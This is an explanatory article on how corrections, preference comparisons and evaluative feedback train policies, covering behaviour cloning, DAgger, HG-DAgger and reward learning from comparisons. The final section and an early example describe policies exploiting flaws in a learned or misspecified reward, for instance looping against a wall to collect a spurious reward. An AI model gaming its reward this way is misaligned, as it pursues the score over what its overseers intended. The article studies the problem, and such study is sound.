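# Corrections, preferences and evaluations: how different kinds of human input shape a learned policy

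## Four ways a person can teach a policy

Learning from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which people's corrections and judgements shape how a program or robot behaves. Engineers use it when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what formula would suit a household robot or a car in city traffic, and list what has happened when a formula was slightly wrong. In one case, a program left a game early because this avoided the penalties for continuing to play. Anyone watching would have objected, but the hard part is turning that objection into a change in behaviour. The available methods use different information from the person and fail in different ways.

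### A corridor of ten cells

In a simple example, a learner starts in cell 1 of a row of ten cells, and the goal is cell 10. At each step, the learner moves one cell left or right, except that a move left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. The task ends when the learner reaches the goal.

The *state* is the cell the learner is in, and the *action* is the move it makes. A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. For the corridor, a policy consists of nine numbers, the probabilities of going right in cells 1 to 9. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the text that comes next. There are too many of these probabilities to list, so a neural network computes them.

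A *reward* is a number that scores a single step. In the corridor, every step has a reward of −1. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, so a straight walk to the goal has a return of −9, and every detour lowers it. Many methods also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but the corridor example doesn't use one. *Reinforcement learning* searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected return.

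The *value* of a state, V(s), is the return to expect from there onwards under a given policy. Take a learner that tosses a fair coin at every step. From cell 4 it needs 78 steps on average to reach the goal, so under this policy cell 4 has a value of −78. From cell 5 the average is 70 steps, and from cell 3 it is 84. Counting the step itself, then, going right in cell 4 leads to an expected return of −71 and going left to −85. Researchers write Q(s, a) for these figures. The *advantage* of an action is how far it beats or falls short of the policy's average in that state:

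A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Going right in cell 4 has an advantage of +7, and going left −7.

If the policy always goes right instead of tossing a coin, cell 4 has a value of −6, going right has an advantage of 0, and going left has an advantage of −2. Going right is as good as before, but it no longer improves on what the policy already does, which matters to anyone who wants to train a policy on praise.

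### One clumsy run, three reactions

Suppose the learner walks from cell 1 to cell 4, turns back to cell 3, and then walks on to the goal. The run takes 11 steps. A person watching can react in several ways.

The teacher can point at the moment of the wrong turn and say "go right here". This is a *correction*, which pairs a state (cell 4) with a better action. She can also make a *comparison* by setting the run beside one that went straight to the goal in 9 steps and saying that the straight one is better. Or she can give *evaluative feedback*, a grade on what the learner did, by pressing a button to approve when the learner, back in cell 3, steps right again. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari et al., 2022) draws the same distinction with a robot that should turn left. The teacher can tell it to go left, tell it that left is better than right, or give it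 a bad mark for going right.

The person does not state a reward in any of these methods. Real tasks usually have no reward that anyone can write down, but the corridor does, which makes it useful for checking what a method has learned.

### Corrections and the behaviour-cloning loss

The simplest way to use a correction is to treat it as an example to copy. *Behaviour cloning* is supervised learning that raises the probability of the actions a person took or prescribed. It does so by minimising a loss:

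L(π) = − Σ log π(a* | s)

The sum runs over every state s for which the person supplied an action a*. If the learner goes right in cell 4 with probability 0.3, the correction "go right here" adds −log 0.3, or about 1.20, to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, it adds about 0.11. The formula contains no reward. Celemin and colleagues explain that minimising this loss is a maximum-likelihood fit of the teacher's policy.

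One correction in cell 4 teaches the policy what to do there, with no trial and error. But the loss treats whatever the person did as the right answer, so the method depends on people who can do the task well. Some corrections require less knowledge. A driving instructor who says "brake a little harder" needs to know the direction of the improvement but not the exact force. Celemin and colleagues classify such *relative* corrections as a separate kind, which takes several rounds to reach the right action.

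### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

A comparison contains no action to copy. To learn from it, one needs an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance of preferring run A to run B depends on the difference between their returns:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

When two options have equal returns, the person has a 50% chance of preferring either one. The chance of preferring the better option rises to 73% if its return is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. The clumsy run's return is 2 lower than the straight run's, so under this model about one judgement in eight would favour the clumsy run. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the formula as a model of a noisy labeller, in which wrong answers are a normal part of the data and are most common when the options are close.

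The predicted choices depend only on the difference between the returns of the two runs. Adding 100 to the return of every run would not change any predicted choice, so we cannot tell from comparisons where the zero of the reward scale lies. The size of the unit is also a convention. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) multiplies the reward by a "rationality" parameter. When the parameter is very large, the person almost always picks the better option, and when it is zero, she picks at random. The 73% figure assumes a value of 1.

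Once the model is in place, comparisons can be used in two ways. One is to train a *reward model*, a network that scores behaviour, so that the Bradley–Terry formula gives high probability to the choices people made. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that scores well. The other is *direct preference learning*, which adjusts the policy itself to fit the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind, DPO, for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization*. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, researchers first used comparisons to learn policies directly, in 2011, and later extended them to reward learning; hardly anyone then used the direct approach until language models revived it.

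So three kinds of human input make four routes, because comparisons can go through a reward model or straight into the policy.

Reinforcement learning on a reward model usually includes a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a starting policy. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) subtracted β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)) from the reward for answering prompt x with text y, where π is the policy being trained, ρ is the original language model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are reliable, and Rafailov and colleagues add that it preserves variety in the answers.

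### What an approving button press means

It is hard to decide what evaluative feedback measures, even though it looks like the easiest input to use because it is already a number. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes competing interpretations, and the press in cell 3 shows how much they differ.

The press could be a label, "right was the correct action in cell 3". Training then only raises the probability of that action in that cell. It could instead be a reward, whose total the learner tries to maximize. Celemin and colleagues warn that using human approval as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning can create positive reward cycles. In the corridor, if the trainer approves every step to the right and stays silent about steps to the left, the learner can keep collecting reward by moving back and forth between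 cells 3 and 4 forever. Or the press could be an estimate of the advantage, meaning "better than what you usually do". Praise should then fade as the policy improves, just as the advantage of going right in cell 4 fell from +7 to 0 above. Zhang and colleagues think this fits the diminishing returns that researchers observe in human feedback. The methods TAMER and COACH grew out of different interpretations of the press.

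A grade also doesn't show which action would have been better. In the corridor this hardly matters, because if "left" is wrong, only "right" remains. But a robot arm has a continuous range of motions, so a bad mark rules out only one of infinitely many.

### What is taken, where it spreads, and what goes wrong

In any real system, the four ways of teaching a policy differ in what input they take from the human, which other situations the lesson carries over to, and how sparse or wrong signals affect them.

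The kind of input a method takes determines who can teach the policy. A correction requires someone who knows what to do. Zhang and colleagues point out that grading requires only the ability to judge performance accurately, not skill at the task. A comparison takes little effort to give because it can be a single bit of information, but that makes it difficult to learn from. The straight run and the clumsy run share nearly all their moves, and the verdict "this one is better" does not identify the left turn in cell 4 as the mistake. Working out which step is to blame is called the *credit assignment* problem.

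How far a person's input spreads depends as much on the learning system as on the person. If the corridor policy is a table of nine separate numbers, behaviour cloning on a correction in cell 4 changes only cell 4. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so the same correction may also change what happens in cells 3 and 5, for better or worse. A reward model can spread the input further by scoring runs that no person has seen. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a form of semi-supervised learning, in which labelled episodes train the reward model and unlabelled ones still help to refine the policy. Reinforcement learning also passes credit from a rewarded step back to the earlier steps that made it possible. All of this is useful when people react to only a small share of what the learner does, but it can also spread the effects of a mistaken judgement.

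### Random error and systematic error

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) separates the precision of feedback from its freedom from bias. Feedback is imprecise when the same person, shown the same behaviour twice, gives different answers. More labels help with this *random error* because the mistakes tend to cancel. Biased feedback is wrong in the same direction each time, and more labels from the same source don't remove this *systematic error*.

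A method named Advise, which Zhang and colleagues describe, makes the difference easy to calculate. It reads button presses as "right" or "wrong" labels and assumes that each is accurate with probability C. If the "right" labels for an action outnumber the "wrong" ones by Δ, the method chooses that action with probability

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If a trainer is accurate 80% of the time, a lead of one approving press makes a move 80% likely to be right, and a lead of three makes it 98% likely. Occasional accidental presses therefore do little lasting harm. But the formula assumes that errors are independent. A trainer who wrongly believes that the goal is in cell 1 will approve the wrong move every time, and the formula will make the learner almost certain that the move is right.

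Real labels contain both random and systematic errors, which can be hard to tell apart. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts for sentiment or as summaries, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts. Some of that disagreement is presumably random variation in choices between nearly equal texts. One pattern in the summaries looks systematic, though. The trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers significantly preferred the results even to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. If so, training on another 60,000 labels from the same people would have reinforced the copying.

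Metz and colleagues list other tendencies, such as giving more positive than negative ratings and preferring long or expert-sounding answers. They expect comparisons of observed behaviour to be the most consistent kind of feedback, and demonstrations without a reference to be among the least consistent, because a demonstrator chooses from a vast number of possibilities. This argument rests on the structure of the task rather than on measurement, although Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores.

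Celemin and colleagues argue that a mistaken correction is relatively easy for a teacher to repair, because its effect is predictable and correct labels can outnumber it. A mistaken punishment may take many more button presses to undo, because none of them shows which action should replace the punished one.

### Other ways of drawing the lines

Each of the four routes is a family of methods, and many systems combine them. Some robots learn both from takeovers, in which a person temporarily controls the robot, and from good/bad ratings of the stretches where the person didn't intervene. Others first learn a behaviour from demonstrations and then refine it with comparisons.

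Published taxonomies classify human input differently. Celemin and colleagues use a two-by-two grid in which feedback either evaluates behaviour or specifies it, and is either absolute or relative. Their grid includes both absolute and relative corrections. Metz and colleagues, who use nine dimensions, classify corrections as relative because a correction refers to something the learner just did. Kaufmann and colleagues use six attributes. They separate improvements that a person makes afterwards from interventions while the learner is acting, because only improvements leave a complete record of what the learner would have done. Zhang and colleagues set ordinary demonstrations aside and survey five other kinds of guidance, including high-level goals and records of where people look.

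Jeon and colleagues, by contrast, go furthest in removing most of the distinctions between kinds of input. They treat every signal as a choice, often an implicit one, that reveals something about a hidden reward. A comparison is a choice between two runs. Switching a robot off is a choice between what it was about to do and standing still. Approval means that the run was at least as good as the one the person expected. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this framework, applying it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and the off-switch together.

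On this view, "go right here" is also a comparison, in which a run that turns right in cell 4 is preferred to the run that turned left, so it could train a reward model as well as a policy. Kaufmann and colleagues note that Jeon and colleagues proposed this reading of corrections without testing it. The framework also covers only what a signal reveals about the reward, not how to train the policy. Two engineers could agree on the meaning of every correction in a dataset, but if one cloned the actions and the other maximised an inferred reward, their policies could behave differently in states that no person ever corrected.

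## Learning from corrections: DAgger and human takeovers

The simplest way to clone a person's behaviour is to record her doing the task and fit a policy to the recording. But someone who does the task well rarely makes mistakes, so the recording has few examples of recovering from them. The trained policy makes small errors, which lead it to states the demonstrator never visited.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, demonstrated the problem with a racing game, Super Tux Kart. A person drove laps of a track that floats in space, where a kart can fall off at any point, and a simple controller learned to steer from the screen images. Recording more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained little about recovering from a mistake. A controller trained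 on a planning program's play in Super Mario Bros. had the same problem. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so the controller had no example of what to do when Mario was right against one, and he often stayed stuck there.

Researchers call this *compounding error*. Supervised learning normally assumes that new cases resemble the training cases, regardless of the program's earlier answers. Driving violates this assumption because bad steering changes the program's next view of the road, whereas mislabeling one photograph has no effect on the next.

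### DAgger step by step

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the expert's advice in the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. The expert does the task, and the learner trains on the recording, as in ordinary behaviour cloning.
2. The learner runs, and the system records every state it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action she would have taken there.
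4. The system adds the new labels to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for some number of rounds, and the engineers keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

In the racing game, each round was one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did.

The first few policies are poor and may spend their time in states that no competent policy would reach. DAgger therefore has an optional setting, β, the probability that the system carries out the expert's action instead of the learner's at a given step. Engineers start with a high β and lower it from round to round. Lowering it gradually made little difference in the Mario game. On stages about 4,250 long, Mario covered an average distance of 3,030 when β halved every round and 2,980 when the expert controlled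 only the first round. Ross and colleagues suspect the small gain came from the expert occasionally freeing Mario when he was stuck, since the early data otherwise contained many copies of the same stuck position.

They also tried DAgger on handwriting recognition, with a program that reads a word letter by letter and uses each prediction to help with the next. Training with the correct previous letter always supplied, which corresponds to cloning, gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. Errors compound less here because the previous prediction is only a small part of the input, and the image of the next letter doesn't depend on it.

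### Two error bounds

How much can compounding cost? Take a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and write J for the expected total cost of a policy. Suppose a cloned policy π disagrees with the expert π* at a rate of ε per step, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Ross and colleagues quote an earlier result of Ross and Bagnell:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

With an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the extra cost can be as high as 10, out of a possible 100. In the worst case, all the error falls on the first step, where the policy has a 10% chance of making a mistake. If that mistake ruins the whole run, the cost is 100, so the expected extra cost is 10.

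Now suppose instead that ε is the error rate on the states that the learner visits. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The proof swaps the learner in for the expert one step at a time. Each swap adds at most u times the chance that the two disagree at that step, and there are T swaps. If mistakes are cheap to recover from, say u = 1, the extra cost is at most 0.1. If a single mistake can ruin the run, u may be as large as T, and the bound is back at 10.

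The hundredfold gap somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. The two error rates of 0.001 aren't equivalent, since a policy that has learned to match the expert on her own states may do much worse elsewhere. And for DAgger itself, Ross and colleagues proved only that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, on all the states collected. The constant doesn't grow with T, but it could easily be larger than 0.1.

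The proof also assumes unlimited runs in every round and a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks do not generally have. With a limited number of runs per round, the theorem requires a number of rounds proportional to u²T², or on the order of 10,000 in this example, whereas the kart needed 15. The theory is more useful for explaining why labels on the learner's own states help than for predicting how many are needed.

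### Is cloning really that much worse?

For over a decade, the comparison of T² with T was the standard argument for interactive teaching. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that much of the gap came from how earlier researchers had analysed cloning. They studied cloning with the log loss, −Σ log π(a* | s), which most practitioners already use.

The argument is about whole runs. The learner and the expert produce the same run until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is in control. A run with a disagreement loses at most the full reward. The older analysis bounded the error at each step by something proportional to 1/n for n demonstrations, then multiplied by the run length T. But the log losses of the steps in a run add up to the negative log-probability of everything the expert did in it, so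 minimising the log loss fits whole runs. This makes the chance of any disagreement in a run proportional to 1/n, without the factor of T.

The T²ε bound is still correct for a policy with a given error rate, but the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given total cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². Foster and colleagues proved that no interactive method can improve on this in every case.

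The result assumes that the expert always chooses the same action in the same state, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, and the same parameters are used at every step of the run. Nearly all practical systems meet the last condition, but human teachers can easily break the other two. If the expert's choices vary, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² again, though Foster and colleagues show that interactive methods then have the same worst case.

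Interaction seems to matter most when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy. In a two-step example from Foster and colleagues, the expert's behaviour at the first step is very complicated, but the correct response at the second is simple. A cloning method has to learn the complicated behaviour, whereas DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn to recover at the second.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that when the learner cannot represent the expert, log-loss cloning again gets worse as sequences get longer, even if the learner can represent a nearly perfect policy. Their barrier also applies to the step-by-step losses that interactive methods such as DAgger use. This does not necessarily mean that DAgger will do a task badly, because they measure how closely the learner reproduces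 the expert's whole distribution of behaviour, and a policy can do a task well without that.

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) made this point for language models in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* They trained an expert model by reinforcement learning, then taught a fresh copy of the original model to imitate it on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems. Because the expert had started from the same model, the student could represent it. Cloning the expert's answers was enough to match its accuracy, and having the expert assess the student's own answers added nothing. When the demonstrations came from a much stronger model, which the student could not represent, cloning fell well short of the expert. They proved that interaction with the expert can still lead to a high task score in such cases, under a condition on how the expert's preferences differ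 from the true reward.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that queries the expert interactively but only needs to represent the expert's value function, meaning how well things will go after each action. In simulated control tasks, the method beat both cloning and DAgger, by the widest margin when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

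The experts in these experiments were programs. A human teacher usually sees more than the learner does, and that alone can make it impossible for the learner to represent her policy. I therefore expect interaction to help when the corrections come from people.

### Counting labels instead of runs

The comparison also depends on how one measures the amount of teaching. Foster and colleagues counted complete runs. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) counted labelled states, and let the learner request a label for a single state from each run. They proved that interactive labels can beat cloning by this measure. If a whole run earns a reward of at most R, and recovering from one mistake loses at most μ of it, interaction has the better guarantee as long as an interactive label costs much less than R/μ times as much as a recorded one. For R = 100 and μ = 1, interactive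 labels could cost ten times as much as recorded ones and still be the better choice.

With half as many labels, the method matched or beat behavior cloning on several of four simulated walking and running tasks. Each task lasted 1,000 steps, and trained networks served as the experts. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

Li and Zhang also describe a situation in which neither expert recordings nor interactive labels are enough on their own. A car drives along the edge of a cliff, with a safe slope on the other side and a rest area beyond it. Recordings of an expert never show how to leave the rest area, because she never ends up there. A learner that starts from nothing and relies only on interactive labels keeps driving off the cliff before it reaches the states where labels would be useful. A modest set of recordings plus a few interactive labels solves the problem. This is a good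 reason to begin with cloning, as DAgger does.

### Continuous actions

The result about log loss does not apply to robots that choose forces and angles from a continuous range. It relies on the learner learning to match the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is possible with words or button presses but not with a steering angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the error of a smooth, deterministic cloned policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert is smooth and the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. On the system they built for the proof, doing nothing eventually worked better than any of the cloned policies.

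That exponential growth in error is a worst case. Foster and colleagues used cloning to train a policy for a simulated walker with continuous joint controls and saw no growth in error as the task got longer. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that two techniques common in robotics reduce the problem. In *action chunking*, the policy commits to several actions at a time. A *diffusion policy* generates actions from random noise and can represent complicated distributions. Even plain cloning can avoid the exponential growth if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states.

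### HG-DAgger: the person decides when to take over

DAgger is awkward for a human expert. If the learner has full control, the expert has to turn a steering wheel that doesn't affect the car, and people rely on seeing the result of one action to choose the next one well. If control switches back and forth at random, the car seems to respond late, and she may start to overcorrect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) compares this to the oscillations that pilots can cause when they fight an aircraft's control system. The labels then no longer show how she would normally drive.

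In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), a person decides when to take control from the learner. The learner drives until she judges that it has entered an unsafe state. She then steers back to safety and returns control when she is ready. The system records her actions only during these takeovers, adds them to the earlier data and retrains the policy by behaviour cloning.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane, one-way road with stationary cars about 30 metres apart, each in a random lane. The policy had to weave between them. It received seven numbers, such as the car's speed and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane, and chose a steering angle and a speed. Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from a policy cloned from 10,000 of the expert's actions. Each then had five more rounds of 2,000 labels, except that HG-DAgger's last round had fewer because the expert no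 longer had to take over as often.

In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner was in control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent delay in the controls had begun to degrade the expert's labels, though they did not test this separately.

A repeat of the experiment used a real car and simulated obstacles. A safety driver watched over the car while a second person, who could see the obstacles, drove with an extra steering wheel and pedals. In the tests, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. HG-DAgger's steering was 21% closer to the human driver's than DAgger's was, on a measure of how much two distributions overlap.

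The reported rates per metre suggest that the cloned policy and the DAgger policy each drove only about a kilometre. One collision versus none over that distance is weak evidence, and Kelly and colleagues warn that the data are too limited for firm conclusions. The six road departures under cloning are harder to attribute to chance, but they are stronger evidence about cloning than about the choice between DAgger and HG-DAgger.

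Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to estimate which states were dangerous for the policy. The policy was an ensemble of neural networks, and the spread of their outputs served as a measure of uncertainty. The researchers recorded this uncertainty at each takeover and set a danger threshold at the average over the last quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, the trained policy collided 12 times as often when it started from a state above the threshold as when it started below it. Later methods go further and infer reward from the moment when a person intervenes.

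Takeovers also have drawbacks. DAgger's bounds assume labels on the states that the learner visits, but HG-DAgger collects none while the learner is driving. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) adds that a long takeover may carry the system far from the states that the policy would visit, so the burden of staying close to the policy falls on the expert.

Robotics groups still use both methods. In *DeMaVLA* (2026), developers improve a clothes-folding robot with takeovers modelled on HG-DAgger, and they treat a falling intervention rate as a sign that they need less new data. In *EgoSteer* (2026), DAgger rounds totalling 8.3 hours raised the average success rate of a robot with dexterous hands from 22.5% to 62.5%. This before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the gain another 8.3 hours of ordinary demonstrations would have produced.

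### What a correction teaches, and how far it reaches

DAgger and HG-DAgger learn only the right action in each state the person labels, not why it is right or how bad the alternative would have been. A correction that prevents a crash has the same weight in the loss as one that tightens a slightly wide turn, unless engineers weight the samples differently. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a system named Sirius weights samples by using the history of interventions to estimate how far to trust each one.

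A correction affects other states only through the parameters they share. The kart's controller multiplied each colour value in a shrunken 25-by-19-pixel image by a weight and added up the results, so changing the weights to fit one correction also changed the steering on other images, most reliably on similar ones. A large network can generalise further, and EgoSteer reports that its robot's recovery skills carried over to new tasks. But the method doesn't check whether an action that suits one state also suits similar states.

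Unlike reinforcement learning, behaviour cloning does not pass credit back to earlier steps. Suppose a car enters a bend too fast and the driver takes over at the edge of the road. HG-DAgger trains the policy to get back from the edge, but it has no label for the moment when the car should have slowed down. DAgger would include that label, since the expert labels the whole run.

The teacher must be able to do the task even from the awkward positions the learner gets into. For takeovers, the teacher must also be quick. Kelly and colleagues advise against using HG-DAgger wherever a person can't spot danger and react in time.

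A policy that imitates the expert perfectly also copies the expert's bad habits. The bounds above compare the learner with the expert, who may be far from optimal. If the expert always brakes late, each new label makes the policy more likely to brake late. Li and Zhang therefore list the expert's performance as a limit on what their method can achieve. Reinforcement learning can in principle outperform the expert, and later robot experiments have compared it with HG-DAgger on this point.

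### When corrections conflict

Labels can also differ when the teacher has made no mistake. Suppose the kart is heading straight for a pillar. On one lap the teacher steers hard left, which the joystick records as −0.8, and on another she steers hard right, at +0.8. Both are good answers. Ross and colleagues fitted their steering controller by squared error, which for a single image means choosing the value y that minimises

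(y + 0.8)² + (y − 0.8)²

The minimum is at y = 0, so the kart drives into the pillar, although nobody told it to. In general, squared error is smallest at the mean of the labels. If seven corrections out of ten were to the left, the minimum would be at −0.32, a gentle left turn that may still hit the pillar.

Switching to the log loss doesn't solve this by itself. If the policy is a bell curve of fixed width around one steering value, its log loss is the squared error multiplied by one constant and added to another, so the best centre is still the mean. The policy must be able to give high probability to both −0.8 and +0.8 and low probability to the values between them. Roboticists usually give this as their reason for using diffusion policies. Even then, the policy may swing left and then right if it chooses afresh at every step instead of committing to a short sequence of actions.

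Conflicting labels are likely to build up in DAgger because it keeps every label. If the teacher decides after the fifth round that passing on the right is safer, her earlier labels stay in the data, and the policy trains on both the old and the new ones.

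## Learning a reward from comparisons: the 2017 Atari and simulated-robot experiments

DAgger and HG-DAgger need a teacher who can do the task. Almost anyone can watch a simulated one-legged robot make two attempts at a backflip and say which looks more like one, even though hardly anyone could steer the robot's joints through it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) based a training method on such comparisons. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons only in much simpler problems, often with hand-written features. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the reward and the policy, and language-model developers later adopted the design.

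### The training loop

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in a game or simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible. The predictions come from the reward model, because the learner never sees the real score.
2. The system cuts clips of one to two seconds from this behaviour and shows a person two of them. She picks the better one, calls a tie, or answers that she can't tell.
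3. Supervised learning keeps refitting the reward model to the answers.

The reward model scores every step in a clip, and the clip's score is the sum of its step scores. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two clips' scores into a probability P that the person prefers a given clip, and training minimises −log P for the clips she chose. A tie counts as half a preference for each clip, and the system discards "can't tell" answers.

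Suppose the model scores clip A at 1 and clip B at 2, and the person prefers A. The model had assigned that answer a 27% probability, so it adds 1.31 to the loss. Training pushes the score of every step in A up and every step in B down, all equally hard, because the answer doesn't show which step made the difference. Only many overlapping comparisons can separate the good steps from others that happened to be in the same clip.

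Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers and averaged their scores. They favored questions about pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They also found that a clip helped train the model much more than a single frame did, and people need a moment to understand what is happening in either case.

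The Bradley–Terry formula treats a wrong answer as almost impossible when one clip is far better than the other. People, however, press the wrong key now and then however easy the question is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. A random answer picks each clip half the time, so the predicted probability becomes

P′ = 0.9 P + 0.05

Suppose the model scores one clip 10 points above another and the person picks the lower one. Under the plain formula, her answer adds 10 to the loss and has about as much effect on the scores as any answer can. With the allowance, it adds 3, and its effect on the scores falls to less than a thousandth of that. An accidental answer therefore does little damage, but a correct answer also has almost no effect when the model scores the worse clip far above the better one.

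### Results on robots and Atari games

The test tasks had a known score, which the researchers hid from the learner. They blacked out the points on the Atari screens. They also kept runs from ending early, because a run that stops whenever the robot falls over reveals part of the task.

The experiments included eight simulated robot tasks, such as running and balancing a pole. Policies trained on 700 labels that a program derived from the true score nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight. Each label compared two 1.5-second clips, so 700 labels covered 35 minutes of footage. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. But on one task, which used a four-legged "ant" robot, human labels did clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer an upright robot.

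The Atari games were harder. People answered 5,500 questions for each of seven games, which covers about half a percent of the 50 million steps the learner played. With the program's labels, the method did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider but fell short of it on Breakout and Space Invaders. Human labels worked about as well as the program's, or slightly worse. In the racing game Enduro, however, training on human labels beat ordinary reinforcement learning with the same type of algorithm. A learner that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, but the human judges gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this is because short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

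The backflip task had no existing score to hide from the learner. A simulated robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. An agent playing the driving game Enduro learned to keep level with the other cars from about 1,300, though changes of scenery disrupted this. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the experiments don't show how well someone outside the team could teach a backflip.

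The human-label results come from a single run per task, so a difference between the results with human and program labels on any one task could be due to chance. The cost is more certain. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for a day of computing.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the design to language models in 2019, and in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes what became the standard sequence. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers, fit a reward model to people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, and then run reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. People compare whole answers instead of clips, and a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned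 model. According to *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning is still the predominant approach and underlies models such as GPT-6 and Claude 5.

### How a judgement spreads

The earlier corridor of ten cells shows how feedback on half a percent of the play can teach a policy what to do in the rest. Suppose a person compares two-step clips, prefers any clip that ends in cell 10, and rates all the others as equal. A reward model can fit these answers by giving 1 to the step into cell 10 and 0 to every other step.

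If the model is a neural network, it also scores steps that weren't in any clip, based on how similar they are to steps that were. So a few labelled clips of the ball getting past the opponent's paddle in Pong can teach the model to reward the same event elsewhere on the screen.

Reinforcement learning then credits earlier decisions for the rewards they lead to. With a discount factor of 0.9, going right is worth 1 from cell 9, 0.9 from cell 8 and 0.43 from cell 1. Going right is now the better move in every cell, although every clip that began in cells 1 to 7 was a tie. In the earlier example of the car that enters a bend too fast, a reward model that penalizes leaving the road could teach the policy to slow down beforehand, if the learner can try the bend at different speeds. HG-DAgger's labels did not teach this. In the Atari experiments the discount factor was 0.99, so a reward 69 steps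 ahead, nearly three times the length of a clip, counts for half as much as an immediate one.

Engineers who can collect even fewer labels may start from a rough guess at the reward. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) keep this guess fixed and use comparisons only to learn an amount to add to it. On a simulated button-pressing task, where a program again gave the labels, they began with a reward inferred from demonstrations. Fine-tuning that reward on comparisons stalled at 20% success, while learning an addition to it reached 100%.

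### When the policy exploits errors in the reward model

Reinforcement learning carries mistakes in the learned reward back just as efficiently. Moving left in cell 1 leaves the learner where it is. Suppose no clip ever showed this move, and the network happens to give it a reward of 0.2. That is small compared with the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, but the learner can collect it at every step indefinitely, which is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2. Even in cell 8, two steps from the goal, turning round is now the better choice, because walking back to bump against the wall is worth 0.96 and reaching the goal is worth 0.90. Going right is still better only in cell 9.

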